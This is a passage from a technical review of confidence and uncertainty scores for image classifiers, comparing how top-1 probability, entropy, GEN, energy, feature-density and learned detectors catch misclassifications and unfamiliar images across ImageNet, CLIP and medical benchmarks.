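When the classifier is fixed, AUGRC and AUROC always favour the same score, because both depend only on the sum of the errors' positions in the ranking. Replacing AURC with AUGRC can therefore reverse a comparison between top-1 probability and entropy on one network only if AUROC and AURC already disagree. In Gogulapati's experiment, AUROC and AURC both slightly favour entropy, so AUGRC must too. Across FD-Shifts, AUGRC could reorder methods that differ in how many very confident errors they make, but it can't clearly separate two scores that rank the images almost identically.

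### A thousand classes

The scores can differ more on ImageNet, and they do. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested them on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They normalised AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one, which makes networks of different accuracy comparable. They tuned on 5,000 images and tested on the other 45,000, repeating this with ten random splits.

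They counted an improvement over top-1 probability only if it exceeded 0.01 on this scale, and entropy without tuning did not meet that threshold on any of the 84 networks.

The size of its disadvantage varied. The table shows two networks chosen for contrast. EfficientNet-V2-XL was very accurate but had an unusually poor ranking, while VGG16 was older and less accurate but its ranking was already good.

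| Network and score | No tuning | Temperature tuned for likelihood | Temperature tuned for AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, top-1 probability | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, entropy | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.194 |
| VGG16, top-1 probability | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| VGG16, entropy | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.184 |

Top-1 probability still did better than entropy when the temperature was tuned for likelihood, the usual way to calibrate a network. Averaged over the 84 networks, with gains below 0.01 counted as zero, the gain over untuned top-1 probability was 0.037 for tuned top-1 probability and 0.016 for tuned entropy. Choosing the temperature that gave the best AURC on the held-out images increased these gains to 0.058 and 0.059. Cattelan and Silva consider differences below 0.003 invisible on a risk-coverage curve, so the two scores performed about equally well when the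 temperature for each was chosen this way.

A low temperature probably helps entropy catch errors by removing the long tail of unlikely classes. Suppose two ImageNet predictions both have a top-1 probability of 0.80. In the first, the other 0.20 is spread evenly over 999 classes, and in the second, it all goes to one other class. At temperature 1, the first has an entropy of 1.88 nats and the second 0.50. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The top-1 probability becomes 0.9999 for the first prediction and 0.94 for the second, and the second is now riskier by both scores.

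The probabilities in the tail may reflect training more than the image. Label smoothing, a common training technique, sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and divides the rest among the other classes. Cattelan and Silva suspect that such techniques cause the poor rankings. They found that networks with very high top-1 probabilities tended to rank errors well, while those with more moderate probabilities could gain the most from tuning. This goes against the common view that overconfidence is why networks fail to detect their own errors.

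Their best method doesn't use probabilities. It subtracts the average $\mu$ from the logits $z$, divides by a measure of their overall size and takes the largest result:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

The exponent $p$ is the only setting to tune, and tuning it on ImageNet takes fewer than 500 labelled images. A large $p$ makes the divisor depend mostly on the largest logits, which reduces the influence of the tail. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, this method lowered the normalised AURC from 0.440 to 0.169. With plain top-1 probability, that network's error rate never fell below 5%, no matter how many images it rejected, but the new score let it classify 55% of the images with a 2% error rate.

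The fix helped 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, including VGG16, no logit-based method gave a worthwhile improvement over plain top-1 probability. After tuning, a network's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The gains carried over to ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set.

### Zero-shot classifiers

Vision-language models provide a second set of comparisons with many classes. The best-known, CLIP, was trained on web images and their captions to convert images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the image and sentence match. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with the embedding of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and applies softmax to the similarities. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on labelled examples of those classes.

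In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) measured error detection for one version of CLIP on 13 datasets. Their "maximum concept matching" score is the top-1 probability. The table gives AUROCs for eight of the datasets and the average over all 13.

| Dataset | Classes | Top-1 probability | Top-1 probability, temperature-scaled | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.783 |
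| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 0.788 | 0.790 | 0.758 |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.855 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.798 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 0.872 | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 0.641 | 0.630 | 0.610 |
| Average of 13 | | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.802 |

Top-1 probability beat entropy on every dataset except Oxford Pets, by an average of 0.016. The number of classes alone doesn't explain the size of the lead, which was 0.031 on EuroSAT with 10 classes and 0.003 on Food-101 with 101.

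*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same figures for the same type of CLIP network. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.807 for top-1 probability and 0.783 for entropy, and top-1 probability also scored higher on the other four datasets. Because the network type is the same, these results confirm the earlier measurement more than they extend it to new models.

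Lafon and colleagues also tested CLIP on a harder task, picking the right caption for an image out of a batch of 1,024. On three large collections of captioned web images, top-1 probability again caught errors better than entropy, with AUROCs of 0.839, 0.888 and 0.917 against 0.825, 0.877 and 0.894.

Neither group reports entropy at a tuned temperature. Temperature scaling barely changed the average for top-1 probability, perhaps because CLIP had already learned its own temperature in training. But on the 84 ImageNet classifiers, choosing the temperature for error detection improved entropy more than top-1 probability, so tuning might also remove part of entropy's deficit on CLIP.

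### The distance to a perfect ranking

Comparing two scores shows which is better, but not how good it is. Rabanser and Papernot measure each score against an ideal that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy $a$ and answers a share $c$ of the images, the ideal accuracy on those images is 1 when $c$ is at most $a$, and $a/c$ otherwise. They call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap.

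Gogulapati's network has an accuracy of 92.9%, so an ideal ranking would leave no errors at 90% coverage. Top-1 probability left 283 errors among 9,000 images, 3.1 percentage points above the ideal. At 50% coverage, it left 8 errors among 5,000 images, only 0.16 points above the ideal.

Rabanser and Papernot name five sources of the gap: ambiguous images, ranking error, a network too simple for the task, chance variation from a finite test set, and imperfect training or unfamiliar images.

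They present these as terms of a formula that limits the gap, but the printed formula fails in a simple case. Suppose a two-class model always answers "1", although the label is 1 for only a tenth of otherwise identical images. At 10% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The ambiguity term is 0.1 and the ranking term is zero. The term for a model that is too simple is also zero, because it compares the chance that the answer is right with the chance that the label is 1, and these are equal here. The five sources are useful as a list of causes, but the sum of their terms doesn't always limit the gap.

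The experiments support the list. On CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to the ideal than a small one. On CIFAR images relabelled by people, the gap was wider for those that annotators disagreed on most.

On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles narrowed the gap most. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels during training, narrowed it slightly. Rabanser and Papernot attribute both gains to better ranking. Averaging the networks' predictions can change the ranking by raising one image's top-1 probability and lowering another's. This is compatible with the earlier experiment on fixed predictions, because an ensemble's average can improve the ranking even if the disagreement among its members is a poor score.

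They also suggest a test for whether a score can be improved, which is to train a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier's ranking is missing some usable information.

### Learning which mistakes a network makes

Top-1 probability and entropy don't depend on which classes share the probability, so they don't reflect that some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. In Gogulapati's experiment, the network misclassified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, which together made up nearly a fifth of its errors. A prediction with 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat is probably more likely to be wrong than one with 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for truck, but both have the same top-1 probability and entropy.

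Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed a score called Rel-U that learns such differences. It gives each pair of classes a weight $d_{ij}$ and calculates

$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j.$$

A pair of classes has a high weight if the network often splits probability between them when it is wrong and seldom does when it is right. A formula computes all the weights from a set of labelled predictions. If the weight is 1 for dog and cat and 0.1 for dog and truck, the first prediction above has a score of 0.18 and the second 0.018. If all pairs of different classes have a weight of 1, the score reduces to $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which DOCTOR uses.

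Dadalto and colleagues report the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct answers. They compared Rel-U with DOCTOR, plain top-1 probability and ODIN, which is top-1 probability after a temperature adjustment and a small change to the image's pixels. They tuned the temperature and the pixel change for every method except plain top-1 probability. In another experiment, they ran DOCTOR and Rel-U without either adjustment. The table combines results from both experiments for networks with ordinary training, in per cent.

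| Network and dataset | Top-1, untuned | DOCTOR, untuned | Rel-U, untuned | ODIN, tuned | DOCTOR, tuned | Rel-U, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |

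Without tuning, Rel-U did no better than plain top-1 probability on three of the four networks. The fairest comparison for tuned Rel-U is ODIN, which is top-1 probability with the same adjustments. Tuned Rel-U let through 5 to 6 percentage points fewer errors than ODIN on three networks, but only 0.2 points fewer on the fourth. These gains are much smaller than a comparison with untuned top-1 probability suggests. They also depend on this particular threshold, since the methods had similar AUROCs.

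Dadalto and colleagues tested a very poorly calibrated ResNet-50 on ImageNet. DOCTOR missed 76.0% of the model's errors and Rel-U missed 51.7%. After temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number using held-out images, DOCTOR missed 55.4% and Rel-U missed 53.0%, so most of Rel-U's lead disappeared.

Lafon and colleagues found that Rel-U did worse than top-1 probability on CLIP, with an average AUROC of 0.807 against 0.818. On ImageNet, its AUROC was only 0.751. ImageNet's thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, and a limited set of labelled predictions may contain too few errors to estimate a weight for each pair.

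### Detecting errors in vision-language models

The simple scores fail most clearly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. CLIP labels only 35.8% of them correctly, and top-1 probability separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.641. Lafon and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's low accuracy, but that can't be the whole reason, because top-1 probability reaches an AUROC of 0.757 on a set of aircraft photographs where CLIP is right only about 18% of the time.

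ViLU trains a small network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The network takes the embedding of the image, the embedding of the predicted class's description, and a weighted mixture of the descriptions of all the candidate classes. The mixture gives the network information about similar alternatives. For example, when CLIP called a container ship an ocean liner, ViLU flagged the error but top-1 probability did not.

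ViLU, trained on each dataset's labelled images, raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.895 on ImageNet and from 0.899 to 0.983 on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the average share of errors accepted across the 13 datasets fell from 70.6% to 29.9%. Temperature scaling barely changed the simple score, so a badly chosen temperature can't explain these gains. By Rabanser and Papernot's test, CLIP's own confidence omits a lot of usable information.

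Lin and colleagues got similar improvements with a simpler method. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the image embeddings of each class, measured how typical a new image was of its predicted class, and averaged the result with top-1 probability. This raised the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.964 on EuroSAT and from 0.807 to 0.875 on ImageNet.

Both methods need labelled images, which plain zero-shot classification doesn't. Those labels could also train a better classifier on the same embeddings, which would avoid some errors instead of flagging them. That would probably be a better use of the labels on EuroSAT, where CLIP gets nearly two-thirds of the images wrong.

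The gains also shrink when a detector is tested on datasets it wasn't trained on. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and applied it to 12 datasets without further training. It let through 68.6% of errors, against 70.5% for top-1 probability. ViLU did worse on four of the datasets according to their figures, although they write that it was better on all 12. On one of the four, a set of car photographs, it let through 84.1% of errors, against 73.4% for top-1 probability. Lin and colleagues' detector also did worse than top-1 probability on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, with an AUROC of 0.688 against 0.761.

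## Images unlike the training data

When the class probabilities are correct, Chow's rule makes top-1 probability the best score for catching mistakes, but no such rule exists for detecting unfamiliar images. If a photograph shows a class missing from the training set, every answer is wrong, so the network's probabilities don't give the chance that any answer is correct. They can still help detect unfamiliar images if they tend to be distributed differently across the classes than they are for familiar images.

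By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector based on a classifier's list of class probabilities compares how often familiar and unfamiliar images produce that list. Take the tied image from the discussion of Chow's rule, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), and the scattered one, with (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Suppose 5% of familiar images produce the tied list and 1% produce the scattered list, compared with 5% and 20% of unfamiliar images. If familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common, a tied list comes from an unfamiliar image half the time and a scattered list 20 times in 21. A detector should then flag the scattered image first, as entropy does, whereas top-1 probability flags the tied image first. But if most of the unfamiliar images closely resembled one or two known classes, the tied list could be the stronger sign of an unfamiliar image. The better score therefore depends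 on which unfamiliar images the classifier receives.

Test designers must also decide how to treat familiar images that the network misclassifies. Hendrycks and Gimpel left them out and compared unfamiliar images only with correctly classified ones. Such a test doesn't penalize a score for flagging ordinary errors as well as new classes, although those errors would be false alarms for someone who wants to detect only unfamiliar images.

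### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that entropy is a poor sign of novelty because it is also high for ambiguous images of a familiar kind. Standard benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 hide this problem because they contain few ambiguous images. The researchers therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which combines MNIST with extra digits that each have several plausible labels. They trained three networks on the mixture and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

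Entropy was low for the clear digits and high for the ambiguous ones, as an aleatoric estimate should be. For the clothing images, it took values across the whole range, so no entropy threshold could separate them from the digits.

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why this should be expected from single networks. In an ensemble, the average entropy of the members equals predictive entropy minus mutual information. If two images have the same predictive entropy, the one with more mutual information must have the lower average, so at least one member gives that image a lower entropy than it gives the other. The smudged digit and the badger from the first section are such a pair. The five networks' entropies for the badger are 0.20, 0.33, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.69 nats, against 0.69 each for the digit. Someone who had trained only one network would probably have got one that gives the badger a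 lower entropy than the digit.

The proof assumes that the two predictive entropies are similar. Mukhoti and colleagues omit this condition when they summarise the result in words, but the claim is false without it. Suppose two networks assign the badger class probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and both assign a clear cat (1, 0). The badger has higher mutual information than the cat, but it also has higher entropy under each network. The argument therefore shows that a single network can confuse unfamiliar images with ambiguous ones, but not that it will confuse them with the clear, familiar images that make up most of an ordinary test set.

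Their remedy measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Just before its final layer, a network has converted the image into a list of numbers $z$, called features. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class's training images. The density at a new image's features is

$$q(z) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training images in class $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar, and the user should then disregard the class probabilities. If the density is high, softmax entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

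Feature density can flag unfamiliar images only if their features are unusual. Training rewards a network only for separating its classes, so it may give a shoe the same features as a digit, a problem called feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues counter it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged. These should keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images. On Dirty-MNIST, the feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two networks without these measures but not in one with both.

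The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images. The ensembles have five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, where the architecture is ResNet-50.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Entropy, one network | Feature density | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
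| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |

On CIFAR-10, plain entropy is only two to four points behind, and the ensemble's predictive entropy beats its mutual information in two of three rows. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that when ambiguity is rare, most of the predictive entropy is epistemic. The ImageNet-O row exaggerates entropy's weakness. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) point out in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* that the set's creators chose images that a ResNet-50 had trouble detecting by its softmax output. A ResNet-50's near-chance results on ImageNet-O therefore partly reflect how the images were chosen.

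Density had its clearest advantage in active learning with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing images by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. However, in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, density was the worst method for detecting mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs.

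### Why confidence often drops anyway

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) begin *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* by noting that one network's softmax output detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 in published tests, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. If the softmax output contained no information about epistemic uncertainty, it should do no better than chance.

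Their explanation starts with the last layer. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$, and its logit is $\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between that vector and the image's features. Training tends to produce weight vectors of similar length that point in evenly spread directions, with the features of each class close to their own vector. The network's filters respond most strongly to the patterns they learned from the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, or an odd combination of them, so its features are weaker and lie further from every class vector. If all the vectors have length 1 and the other classes are equally far away, then

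$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the nearest class. With ten classes, a feature length of 8 and a cosine of 0.9, top-1 probability is 0.997. Halving the length lowers it to 0.86, just as doubling the temperature would. Halving the cosine as well lowers it to 0.51. In this formula, the other classes always share the remaining probability equally, so entropy and top-1 probability rank all images alike. It explains why both scores work, but gives no reason to prefer either.

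The account also explains why photographs may not follow Gal and Ghahramani's sketch, in which confidence keeps rising beyond the training data. With one or two input dimensions, the obvious way to leave the data is to magnify an input, which magnifies the features and raises confidence. Pixel values have fixed limits, and a photograph of a new object isn't a magnified photograph of an old one. In one test, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence all had digit-like features. In another, they fixed the class vectors at badly spaced angles before training a small network on three digits. Accuracy stayed near 99.5%, but the network became much worse at detecting that images of clothing were unlike its training data.

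To measure where softmax confidence fails, they then trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image sets, using the other four as unfamiliar images. AUROC averaged 0.877 for top-1 probability, 0.884 for entropy and 0.926 for feature density. They attribute the 0.042 gap between entropy and density to overconfident extrapolation and to confusion with ambiguous images. They attribute the 0.074 gap between density and a perfect score to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. The 0.074 is best read as an upper limit, since it also includes the effect of any flaw in the fitted density. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the overlap nearly vanished, and even top-1 probability averaged 0.990, but those tests involved easy distinctions, such as telling satellite images from pets.

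The two groups disagree less than it may seem. Pearce and colleagues limit their claim to datasets with little ambiguity. In the published version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) note that feature density also did better than softmax scores in Pearce's own experiments. Softmax scores detect novel images reasonably well when familiar images are mostly clear, but poorly when many are ambiguous.

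### Entropy against top-1 probability on new classes

With ten classes, entropy usually detects unfamiliar images slightly better than top-1 probability. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both scores for six groups of CIFAR-10 models, tested on CIFAR-100 and on street numbers. Entropy had the higher AUROC in all twelve comparisons, by 0.0015 to 0.0054. In the ResNet-18 experiments by Pearce and colleagues, its lead was 0.003 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.020 for the CIFAR-100 networks, which fits the idea that the two scores can differ more when there are more classes. But the lead was also 0.013 for Fashion-MNIST, which has only ten classes. FD-Shifts likewise found an advantage for entropy of about 1% or less on unseen classes.

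How much entropy improves on top-1 probability depends on how the network was trained. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy did not significantly beat top-1 probability for ordinary, overconfident networks. Entropy helped much more for networks trained with a loss that keeps the entropy of their outputs high.

Galil and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 525 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They drew unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21k, after removing classes that overlap with the familiar ones. For example, they removed "bear" because ImageNet already contains "brown bear". For each network, they calculated the average confidence on 150 images of every remaining class and sorted the classes by it, because unfamiliar classes that receive high confidence are hard to detect. They formed eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from level 0 (easiest)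 to level 10 (hardest), and tested the network on 50 other images per class. At level 10, detection was close to chance. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost identical to the monarch, a familiar class. Every network labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

In most cases, entropy detected the new classes better than top-1 probability did. In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, an earlier version with 484 networks, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) found that the median network benefited from entropy at most levels, but not at levels 7 to 9.

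Lookalikes may explain the exception. A network that mistakes a viceroy butterfly for a monarch gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the probabilities of the other classes add little useful information to the entropy. The benchmark's design may also contribute, because Galil and colleagues sorted the classes separately for each score to avoid favoring either one. As a result, entropy and top-1 probability are tested on different classes at level 8. Measuring how much of the reversal comes from the scores themselves would require comparing them on identical images.

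In the same experiments, Galil and colleagues averaged 30 passes with Monte Carlo dropout and took the entropy of the average. This beat top-1 probability from one ordinary pass, but at most levels it only slightly beat the entropy of one ordinary pass. Much of dropout's apparent benefit therefore came from the switch to entropy, which requires no extra passes.

### Using the tail

If entropy helps because it takes the smaller probabilities into account, a score that gives them still more weight might help further. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, propose the generalised entropy

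$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma},$$

where the sum covers only the $M$ most probable classes and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, the documentation for a software library, gives 0.1 as the value the paper proposes. Such a small exponent makes the score behave almost like a count of the classes with any noticeable probability. Here are two predictions over 11 classes, with all classes included in the sum.

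| Class probabilities | Top-1 probability | Entropy | GEN, $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, one rival at 0.01, nine at 0 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 1.26 |
| 0.99, ten rivals at 0.001 each | 0.99 | 0.079 | 5.64 |

Top-1 probability can't separate the two. Entropy is 41% higher for the second, and GEN is more than four times as high.

This difference doesn't matter under Chow's rule, because both answers have a 1% chance of being wrong if the probabilities are correct, but it may matter for detecting new classes. Training pushes the output for a familiar image towards certainty about one class, so Liu and colleagues treat even a small departure from that pattern as a sign of an unfamiliar image. A photograph of a new object may weakly match many classes, and the probabilities those classes receive can be informative even when they are too small to affect the chance of error.

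GEN's sensitivity to tiny probabilities is also why it leaves the least likely classes out of its sum. With 1,000 classes, 990 of them might have a probability of one in ten million each. Their combined probability would be only about a ten-thousandth, but each would add 0.20 to the score, or about 198 in total. Random variation in these tiny values would then affect the score more than differences among the other ten classes.

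Liu and colleagues tested GEN on six ImageNet classifiers and report that its average AUROC was at least 3.5% higher than that of competing methods that need only a trained network. With a Swin transformer, one of the six, GEN's AUROC was 0.947 on a broad collection of unfamiliar photographs and 0.894 on textures. The energy score, which uses the logits directly, scored 0.912 and 0.828.

### Scores that bypass softmax

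Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The cat, dog and fox network gives the same probabilities for the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0 as for 11.95, 10.69 and 10. The maximum logit score is the largest logit, 1.95 or 11.95, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar image. The energy score uses $\ln\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, a smooth version of the maximum, which gives 2.30 and 12.30. The logarithm of top-1 probability is the maximum logit minus this smooth maximum, so it is −0.35 in both cases. Whether the level helps depends on the network. In the study by Galil and colleagues, switching from top-1 probability to maximum logit made most of the 525 networks worse at detecting new classes, but it helped vision transformers. The best network, a large vision transformer, improved by 10.6%.

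No score performs best overall in recent benchmarks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They sorted unfamiliar image sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training set in CLIP's embeddings. For each group, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The table lists the scores that met this standard most consistently.

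| Task | Convolutional network (VGG-13) | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | GEN, top-1 probability, trained confidence outputs | GEN, top-1 probability |
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Middle | Energy, and scores based on features | Error in reconstructing the features |
| Far | Scores based on features | Scores based on what the main directions of the features leave out, and pNML, which uses both features and probabilities |

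Top-1 probability and GEN are among the leading scores for detecting ordinary errors, but not when the images are unfamiliar. These datasets have at most 200 classes, so the results are weak evidence of how GEN performs on ImageNet, for which Liu and colleagues designed the cut-off. In a smaller test on 47 ImageNet models, a version of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales the features ranked first most often, but in only 34% of comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. None of the 21 detectors in that study was best for all the networks either.

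Users usually can't know in advance how far unfamiliar images will be from the training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of a network's features alone. When they fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, the average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed choice. But each shortlist contained about eight scores, so a user would still have to choose among them. On vision transformers and ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size.

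### Confident errors on altered images

An image can also be unfamiliar even when its class is familiar, like a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog. Such an image still has a right answer, so the task is again to catch errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 20 scores on this task with five ImageNet networks and 77 sets of altered or unusual images, including 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and artistic renditions. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the networks.

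| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| DOCTOR (sum of squares) | 0.8514 | 0.8520 | 0.8286 |
| GEN | 0.7993 | 0.8149 | 0.8027 |
| Maximum logit | 0.8016 | 0.8083 | 0.7854 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Scores designed for unfamiliar images detect errors less well than top-1 probability here, and the Mahalanobis score is worse than chance on the vision transformer. GEN trails top-1 probability by 0.03 to 0.05, although it was among the best scores for ordinary errors in the benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. ImageNet's longer tail of classes and the altered images may both contribute to the difference. The comparison omits Shannon entropy, which is more sensitive to small probabilities than DOCTOR and less sensitive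 than GEN. Its result would therefore probably fall between theirs, slightly to clearly behind top-1 probability.

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, adds a check on the features. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, then measures how far the remainder lies from that of training images in the predicted class. The method converts both this distance and top-1 probability into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, $s_{\text{feat}}$ and $s_{\text{top}}$, where low values are suspicious. The combined confidence is

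$$w \ln s_{\text{top}} + (1-w)\ln s_{\text{feat}}.$$

Suppose one image has percentiles of 0.40 for top-1 probability and 0.01 for features, and another has 0.10 and 0.50. With a weight of $w = 0.70$ on top-1 probability, their confidences are −2.02 and −1.82, so the first image is more suspect because of its unusual features. With $w = 0.95$, they are −1.10 and −2.22, so the second is more suspect because of its lower top-1 probability. The weight is tuned on validation images, and it ranged from 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose top-1 probability ranks errors least well, to 0.95 for the networks whose top-1 probability ranks them best.

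Across all five networks, CANARY matched or beat top-1 probability on excess AURC in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the three losses were negligible. The gains were also small, ranging from 0.0008 to 0.0088 in AUROC for the networks in the table. These averages cover all errors, so they don't measure how many of the most confident mistakes the method catches.

Shin and Kim motivate the method by noting that top-1 probability is insensitive to small changes in 767 of the 768 feature directions of ViT-B/16. This is true of any smooth score that reduces the features to one number, including entropy and CANARY itself, so it doesn't explain the improvement on its own. Their experiments provide better support. Distances measured in the full feature space added little to top-1 probability because they mostly repeated its information about the classes, while distances in the leftover directions added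 more. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's features are entirely typical of the wrong class.

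## Studies in medical, driving and other applied imaging

A hospital can pass the cases its image classifier is least certain about to a doctor. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested whether newer confidence scores find the classifier's mistakes better than the softmax probability of the predicted class. They compared nine scores, including this baseline, on tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retina photographs. The alternatives included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of three networks, DOCTOR and ConfidNet.

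None of the methods consistently beat the baseline. Ensembles were more accurate on all six datasets but did not reliably rank their remaining errors better. FD-Shifts later led to much the same conclusion on a wider range of images. The breast ultrasound result is weak evidence on its own, because the test set has about 156 images and the baseline network misclassified only about 40 of them.

All six datasets had AUROCs above 0.75, but on most of them a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct answers still missed a large share of the errors. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and the threshold flags 180 of those and half of the 100 errors. A doctor then reviews 230 scans, and 50 errors remain among the other 770. The classifier's accuracy on those 770 is only 93.5%, compared with 90% on all 1,000. The benefit to patients also depends on how well the doctor reads the 230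 scans, which a benchmark of scores doesn't measure. Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even expert readers.

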